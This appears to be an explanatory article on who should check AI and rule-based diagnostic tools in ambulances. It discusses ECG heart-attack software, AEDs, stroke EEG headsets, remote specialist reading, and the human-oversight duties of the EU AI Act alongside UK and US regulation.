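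The tests could also make crews more likely to dismiss real alarms, because they know that some alarms are fake. Buser and colleagues warn of another error, in which a screener who has just learned that a bag contains no fake wrongly assumes that the bag is safe.

A service would gain little in return. If it inserted fake ECGs at the airport's rate, a paramedic who records 250 ECGs a year would see about seven fakes a year and need 14 years to see 100. The same paramedic could read 100 stored STEMI ECGs in a year, away from patients.

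## Must the paramedic be the one who checks?

In an ambulance service with 1,000 paramedics, having each paramedic read ten practice tracings a week would take about as many hours as five full-time posts. Those hours would almost be enough to keep one specialist on duty day and night to read tracings for every crew. A service could also use a machine that makes the decision itself, like an automated defibrillator, or one that reads a signal no paramedic has learned to read. European, British and American law allows all three arrangements, and none of it specifies how many errors the person who checks must catch.

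### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles concern the people who use AI tools.

Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies whether or not a tool is high-risk. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An ambulance service must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

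Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the part of the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. The trial with AI-trained doctors showed that awareness alone is weak protection. The article applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't require a person to reread every signal.

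Article 26 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) covers the organisation that uses the tool. It requires a service to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The service must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If the service has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the manufacturer and the authorities.

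The article lets the service organise its own staff, so the service could assign oversight to a hospital cardiologist instead of the paramedic. The word "authority" may matter as much as "competence". If a paramedic correctly suspects a heart attack, but the heart centre can turn the paramedic away because the tracing is just under the threshold, the paramedic has the competence to overrule the software but not the authority.

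### Which ambulance tools count as high-risk?

An AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI, so a neural network that diagnoses heart attacks would almost certainly qualify. Annex III of the Act also lists tools that evaluate emergency calls, decide where to send ambulances or rank emergency patients by urgency.

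The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of an assistant that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, which closely matches the cardiac arrest tool in Copenhagen. The assistant counts as high-risk even though a person makes the final decision, while a program that only transcribes the call does not. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reports that the Commission has set no timetable for adopting them.

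| Ambulance tool | Probable status under the AI Act | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that diagnoses heart attacks | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Stroke headset with trained software | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Program that flags cardiac arrests in emergency calls | High-risk, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Program that only transcribes calls | Not high-risk | – |
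| ECG program that follows rules written by people | Possibly not an AI system at all | – |

The last row covers most of the software now on ambulance monitors. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a 40-year-old algorithm may not count as AI. If a high-risk model is already on sale when the duties begin, they generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Some manufacturers already avoid updating older monitors because changes need new approval, and the Act could give them another reason to leave old programs unchanged.

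The Omnibus postponed both dates, originally August 2026 and August 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). That standard covers quality management, so manufacturers still have no official standard to follow when designing for human oversight.

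The duties could be narrowed again before they take effect. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where medical device law and other product laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. This could relax Article 14 for manufacturers, but not Article 26, which is not among the articles the Commission may limit. A separate Commission proposal would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. An ambulance service that used a neural network to read ECGs would then no longer have a direct duty under the Act to choose competent overseers. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) shows that device manufacturers had lobbied for a single route through medical device law and were disappointed with the May 2026 political agreement on the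 Omnibus.

### Does any rule test the person who checks?

Article 26 doesn't define "necessary competence", and researchers are still debating how an inspector could measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could show that a paramedic had attended a course, but the paramedic in the West Midlands case had attended one too. A service needs to know how many of the tool's errors a paramedic catches and how many of its correct answers they overrule, and an experiment would measure both.

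Britain regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, under regulations from 2002, and has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the market. Manufacturers must show that their product is safe and performs as intended, but the regulations leave testing its users to universities, employers and the HCPC.

American law comes closer to describing a human check. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician could independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a signal such as an ECG, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates that software as a device. Most states require new paramedics to pass an exam that includes cardiology, but the exam doesn't measure how well they catch software errors.

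Besides the manufacturers' manuals already mentioned, which call for review by a "physician" or "doctor", HSSIB found one that specifies "qualified medical personnel". Many ambulance crews have no doctor, so they fail the stricter wording on every call if it is read literally. The manuals also don't explain how a service should judge who is qualified. But the wording helps a manufacturer argue, after a missed heart attack, that someone else should have caught it.

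### A specialist who reads for many crews

Most modern monitors can send a tracing to a hospital within seconds. A cardiologist or another trained reader interprets it, tells the crew where to go and, if necessary, calls out the heart attack team. This reader sees far more heart attacks than any paramedic.

The English trust that records 19,000 ECGs a month would have about 26 to read each hour. At 113 seconds each, the average for physicians in the trial described earlier, that would take 49 minutes of every hour. Calls come in bursts, so the trust would need at least two readers on duty at all times, which would require a team of about 11. At the Los Angeles rates, each of the 11 would read about 300 STEMIs a year, roughly 80 times as many as a paramedic. The software would have missed about 22 of those 300.

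No English trust seems to work like this. Crews usually decide for themselves when to ask for advice, which makes the service much cheaper but leaves out the patients who need it most. The crew that judged the 29-year-old woman's tracing normal had no reason to phone anyone. The trust that treated the 33-year-old man noted that the crew could have discussed him with the heart centre if they had recognised the STEMI, but recognising it was the hard part. A phone line for doubtful cases therefore helps crews who are unsure much more than crews who are confident but wrong.

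*Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Tomczak, Gawinski and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 publications on sending ECGs from ambulances. Sending them was associated with faster treatment and fewer false activations, and one meta-analysis suggested it might reduce deaths. Remote specialists' STEMI calls were more often right than those of crews deciding alone. Tomczak and colleagues think remote reading matters most for patients with left bundle branch block, a pacemaker or vague ST changes. In the German quiz, physicians were more than twice as likely as paramedics to recognise a pacemaker rhythm, which supports that view.

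Most of this evidence is observational, and the gain in speed may have little to do with better reading. A hospital that receives a tracing 20 minutes before the patient can get its team ready, even if the crew's diagnosis was correct. The evidence on accuracy mostly suggests fewer false alarms. In the studies pooled by Alrawashdeh and colleagues, remote specialists missed more than a quarter of STEMIs, which gives no reason to assume that a specialist will find the heart attacks that a crew misses.

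A consultant at an English hospital told HSSIB that the hospital had opened a phone line for crews treating a patient with a suspected STEMI. A cardiology nurse answered during the day and a registrar or consultant at night, and crews also sent the tracing. After this, the share of activations that were false fell from 33% to less than 5%, or from about 49 false activations for every 100 genuine ones to about five.

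HSSIB gives no figure for the patients the phone line turned away. If a missed heart attack is ten times as bad as a false activation, preventing 44 false activations is worth it as long as the line wrongly rejects no more than about four of every 100 genuine heart attacks. The hospital could check how many it wrongly rejects by following up everyone it refused. The figures come from one consultant's account, and the hospital may have changed other things at the same time.

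### Who answers the phone?

The value of remote advice depends on the skill of the person who gives it. Most ambulance trusts in England run clinical support hubs that crews can call, but HSSIB found that the paramedics who staff them typically had no extra training, education or experience in reading ECGs. In some hubs, they held the same grade as the crews who called them. Investigators heard about one paramedic who had worked on an advice line for ten years without seeing a patient and did not know what to do with an ECG a crew had sent.

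Newly qualified paramedics still found the hubs invaluable for less obvious tracings. A second reader can help without being more skilled, if the two make different mistakes and the second is under less pressure. But the hub that HSSIB visited was noisy, and its staff could not see patients or their medical histories. A colleague with the same training is also likely to miss the same lateral STEMI.

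Heart centres have the expertise, but the NHS does not pay them to advise crews. Some centres told crews they were "not an advice line". One newly qualified paramedic had not considered ringing the centre during an incident, and the ambulance service had recently said not to in a briefing.

Centres report much better contact. In a 2023 NHS England survey, 55 of 64 said they had direct communication with ambulance services, and 48 had a named role to answer a dedicated line at all hours. That role was usually a coronary care nurse (59%) or a specialist cardiac nurse (14%), and less often a registrar (8%) or consultant (2%). An experienced cardiac nurse may read ECGs very well, but some crews said they had reached only a receptionist, or a nurse who might not work in cardiology. The survey did not assess whether the lines were effective.

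HSSIB recommended that the NHS require every heart centre to offer two-way communication with crews. It also described a German system in which a consultant reviews test results by video and helps decide where the patient should go. Crews using this system know the qualifications of the person reading the results, but a consultant has to be available whenever a crew needs one.

### Lost signals and missing context

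A remote specialist can't read a tracing that doesn't arrive, and mobile coverage tends to be worst in rural areas. The Victorian figures on cardiac arrest suggest that rural paramedics also see the fewest emergencies. If a service let its crews' own reading skills lapse because specialists read the tracings, the least practised paramedics would have to make the hardest decisions alone.

Delay matters less, because most replies should come well within the time allowed for reading the ECG. A service could set a limit of, say, three minutes, after which the crew acts on its own reading and the printout.

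Tomczak and colleagues point out that a remote doctor can't examine the patient and depends on what the crew passes on. A slight ST rise means different things in a grey, sweating man of 60 and a well-looking man of 25 who has a sharp pain when he breathes in. A crew that has already decided the problem is anxiety may describe the patient in a way that leads the specialist to agree. Sending the tracing before the crew gives its opinion would give the specialist a chance to disagree.

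The specialist is therefore best placed to catch a misread tracing, and the crew is best placed to catch a bad recording. Nobody in the hospital can see that the electrodes were on the torso or that the crew left the age and sex blank. The hospital is responsible for its specialist's advice. The ambulance service is responsible for the recording, for what the crew told the specialist and for choosing an advice line with qualified staff. In England, employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, but the HCPC can still discipline a paramedic. A crew that asks for advice and follows it is in a much stronger position than one that never asked, which is a good reason for a service to make asking easy.

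### A machine that decides alone

An automated external defibrillator (AED) makes a diagnosis that nobody checks before it affects treatment. A rescuer sticks two pads on the chest of a person who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The pads record one view of the heart's electrical activity, and the software looks for rhythms that a shock may correct. These are ventricular fibrillation, in which the main pumping chambers quiver, and very fast ventricular tachycardia.

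The software first checks for loose pads and movement, which is why the device tells everyone to stand clear. It then divides the recording into pieces a few seconds long and measures features such as the height, rate and regularity of the waves. For a flat line or an organised rhythm, it advises no shock. If enough of the pieces look shockable, the device charges and either delivers the shock or asks the rescuer to press a button. Otherwise it doesn't charge, so a bystander can't shock someone who has only fainted.

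The American Heart Association published performance goals for this software in 1997. A device should recognise more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation (the kind with tall waves) and more than 75% of cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia. It should withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of flat lines. The goals are stricter for withholding shocks because an unnecessary shock can harm someone whose heart is beating, while a device that misses a shockable rhythm can detect it when it analyses the rhythm again about two minutes later.

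AEDs perform less well in real emergencies than the goals suggest. In 2001, Russell MacDonald and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 analyses by AEDs outside hospital. The devices advised a shock for roughly four in five shockable rhythms and almost never for any other. Users caused some of the misses, for example by moving the patient during the analysis.

Defibrillators that read the heart rhythm themselves seem to give fewer inappropriate shocks than people do, but they take longer. In 2007, Jo Kramer-Johansen and colleagues compared staff and device readings in cardiac arrests inside and outside hospital. About 26% of shocks were inappropriate when staff read the rhythm, compared with 6% when the device did. Chest compressions stopped for about 15 seconds before a shock when staff read the rhythm, compared with 22 seconds when the device did. Blood stops flowing during these pauses,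 so a few seconds may matter. The staff and patients differed between the two methods, so the exact size of either gap is uncertain.

The Australian state of Victoria provides a more direct test, because its paramedics read the rhythm themselves until 2012, when the ambulance service switched to letting the device analyse it. Ziad Nehme and colleagues reported in 2017 that after the switch, more patients with a shockable rhythm received a shock within two minutes of the crew's arrival, but the odds of surviving to leave hospital were about 29% lower for patients with such a rhythm. Longer pauses in compressions are a plausible explanation. The study compared periods before and after the switch, so other changes may have contributed. The result is still a reason not to judge a machine only by how well it reads the signal.

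### Why not let ECG software do the same?

An AED's task is easier than that of software that looks for heart attacks. It only has to decide whether to shock, and rescuers use it only on people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally. Suppose a quarter of these people have a shockable rhythm, and the device has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Then 97% of its decisions to shock would be right. ECG software with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in only 65% of its STEMI alarms, because only 2% of the patients have a STEMI.

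Experts also agree about most shockable rhythms, but the cardiologists in the Los Angeles study often disagreed about difficult ECG tracings. An AED repeats its analysis automatically, while an ECG machine that misses a heart attack analyzes again only if the crew records another ECG.

Regulators ask for stronger evidence when nobody checks the machine. European law puts AEDs in class III, the highest-risk class of medical device, because their built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment. The FDA also puts them in its highest class and requires approval before sale. A manufacturer should expect similar demands if it wants its ECG software to send patients to a heart centre without a paramedic's or doctor's agreement. It would also need results from ordinary ambulance patients, since much of the research on neural networks covers only people already suspected of having a heart attack.

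A service could still let the software decide within narrow limits, without letting it send a patient home. In Victoria, for example, ordinary paramedics could not overrule the software's STEMI alarms. The monitor could also be set not to interpret a poor recording until the crew had checked the electrodes.

With an AED, the rescuer can catch mistakes in how it is used, such as a loose pad or a patient who is awake. If the AED misreads a clean signal, the error usually stands until the next analysis, though a paramedic who can read the rhythm can overrule it with a manual defibrillator. The manufacturer is responsible for the software when people use the device as instructed. The ambulance service is responsible for training, charged batteries and in-date pads, and the rescuer is responsible for following the instructions. No one expects a bystander to take responsibility for fibrillation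 that the device missed.

### A signal the crew cannot read

Stroke headsets are a harder case because they are meant to guide professionals who can't make the reading without them. In the Netherlands, 54% of patients with a large vessel occlusion go first to a hospital that cannot remove the clot, according to Onderzoek met mensen, the Dutch register of medical research. Transferring them delays treatment by an hour on average. Crews can't reliably tell these patients from others with a suspected stroke by their symptoms, so a device that could would be useful.

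Brain tissue that is short of blood produces slower electrical waves, usually on one side. Software can measure the balance between slow and faster waves, or the difference between the two halves of the brain. The ELECTRA-STROKE study by van Stigt and colleagues, described earlier, tested both in ambulances. Its main measure, the ratio of theta waves to the slightly faster alpha waves, scored 0.80, and a measure of asymmetry in the slowest waves scored 0.91. The score is the chance that a random patient with a blocked artery ranks above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

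The 0.91 describes only the usable recordings. According to the register, 32% were too poor to analyse. That group included nine of the 15 patients with a blocked artery (60%), compared with about 31% of the other patients. The numbers are small, but patients with a severe stroke may be restless or unable to follow instructions, so the headset may fail most often in the people it is meant to find. If a failed recording counts as a miss, the best measure found four of 15 blocked arteries, or 27%, compared with 80% on usable recordings.

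A service could instead treat every failed recording as an alarm. In ELECTRA-STROKE, that would have sent 13 of the 15 patients with a blocked artery to a specialist hospital, along with about 100 without one. The extra patients would travel further and might wait longer for drugs that dissolve smaller clots. Fixing the recordings would be better. NEJM Clinician notes that industry partly funded the study and that some of the researchers had a financial stake in the technology, so independent results would be valuable.

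### The StrokePointer trials

The Dutch company TrianecT has developed StrokePointer to deal with the poor recordings. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Clinical Evaluation of EEG Device for the Triage of Stroke Patients* describes a headset with dry electrodes, a small case with an Android phone and an amplifier, and software that records and analyses the signal. Dry electrodes need no gel, so a crew can make the recording in less than five minutes.

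Amsterdam University Medical Centers began a trial of StrokePointer in ambulances in July 2025 and plans to include 275 patients. The Dutch register appears to list the same project as CROSSROADS-EEG. The project's two main outcomes are the share of recordings that work and how accurately the device detects a blocked artery at the front of the brain.

The trial will probably answer the question about recordings better than the one about accuracy. If between 5% and 9% of the patients have a blocked artery, as in the two earlier Dutch studies, the trial will include only about 13 to 25 such patients. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points with 25 patients and about 22 with 13. Finding out whether the headset misses one blocked artery in ten or one in three would require a much larger study.

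Neither the crews nor the hospital doctors interpret the recordings during the trial, and the results do not affect anyone's treatment. The trial is therefore safe, but it can't show how crews would respond to an alarm. They might follow it too readily, since they have no reading of their own to compare it with, or ignore it when the patient seems only mildly ill.

### What can the crew still check?

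Paramedics can prevent many of the headset's failures without knowing how to read brain waves. In ELECTRA-STROKE, most of the undetected blocked arteries were in patients whose recordings were too poor to use. A crew that parts the patient's hair, presses the electrodes closer to the scalp and records again may therefore save more patients than one trained to interpret the signal. A second attempt takes up to five minutes, so the service needs a rule about how often to try.

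The crew can also compare the result with the patient. Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a blockage on the left usually weakens the right arm and leg. If the device reported which side of the brain was affected, a paramedic could notice when that didn't match the patient's weakness. The crew should also call a stroke doctor if the device reports no blockage but the patient suddenly can't move one side, can't speak and keeps looking away from the weak side. Paramedics practise the skills for these checks on every suspected stroke, and they see far more suspected strokes than blocked arteries.

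Finally, the crew can check whether the patient resembles the people in the research. The StrokePointer trial accepts adults whose symptoms began, or who were last seen well, within the past 24 hours, and excludes anyone with a scalp injury or infection where the headset sits. It would exclude a 15-year-old, or someone who fell and cut their head in that area. An old stroke or epilepsy can also change the brain's electrical activity, so the manufacturer would need to say whether the result is still valid for these patients. A short card could list the exclusions.

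None of this would reveal that the software had misread a clean recording from a typical patient. The hospital would find that error, because patients with a suspected stroke have a brain scan soon after they arrive, and a scan of the arteries can show a large blockage. By then the crew has chosen the hospital. If the headset wrongly clears a patient who then goes to the nearest hospital, that patient is in the same position as the 54% who go there first now. The harm is greater if the crew would have driven to the specialist centre without the headset. A service could avoid this by using the headset to redirect patients to the specialist centre but never away from it.

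The scans would also let a service measure the headset's errors more easily than an ECG machine's, if hospitals reported scan results for everyone the crew tested, including patients whose recordings failed. The manufacturer would be responsible for the accuracy it claimed, and the service for choosing the headset, setting the rule about which hospital to use and monitoring the results. A paramedic can fairly be held responsible for a loose electrode or an ignored "poor signal" message, but not for the software misreading a clean recording. Under Article 26, a competent overseer of such a tool could be a stroke specialist who reviews its results every month, alongside a crew that knows when not to use it.
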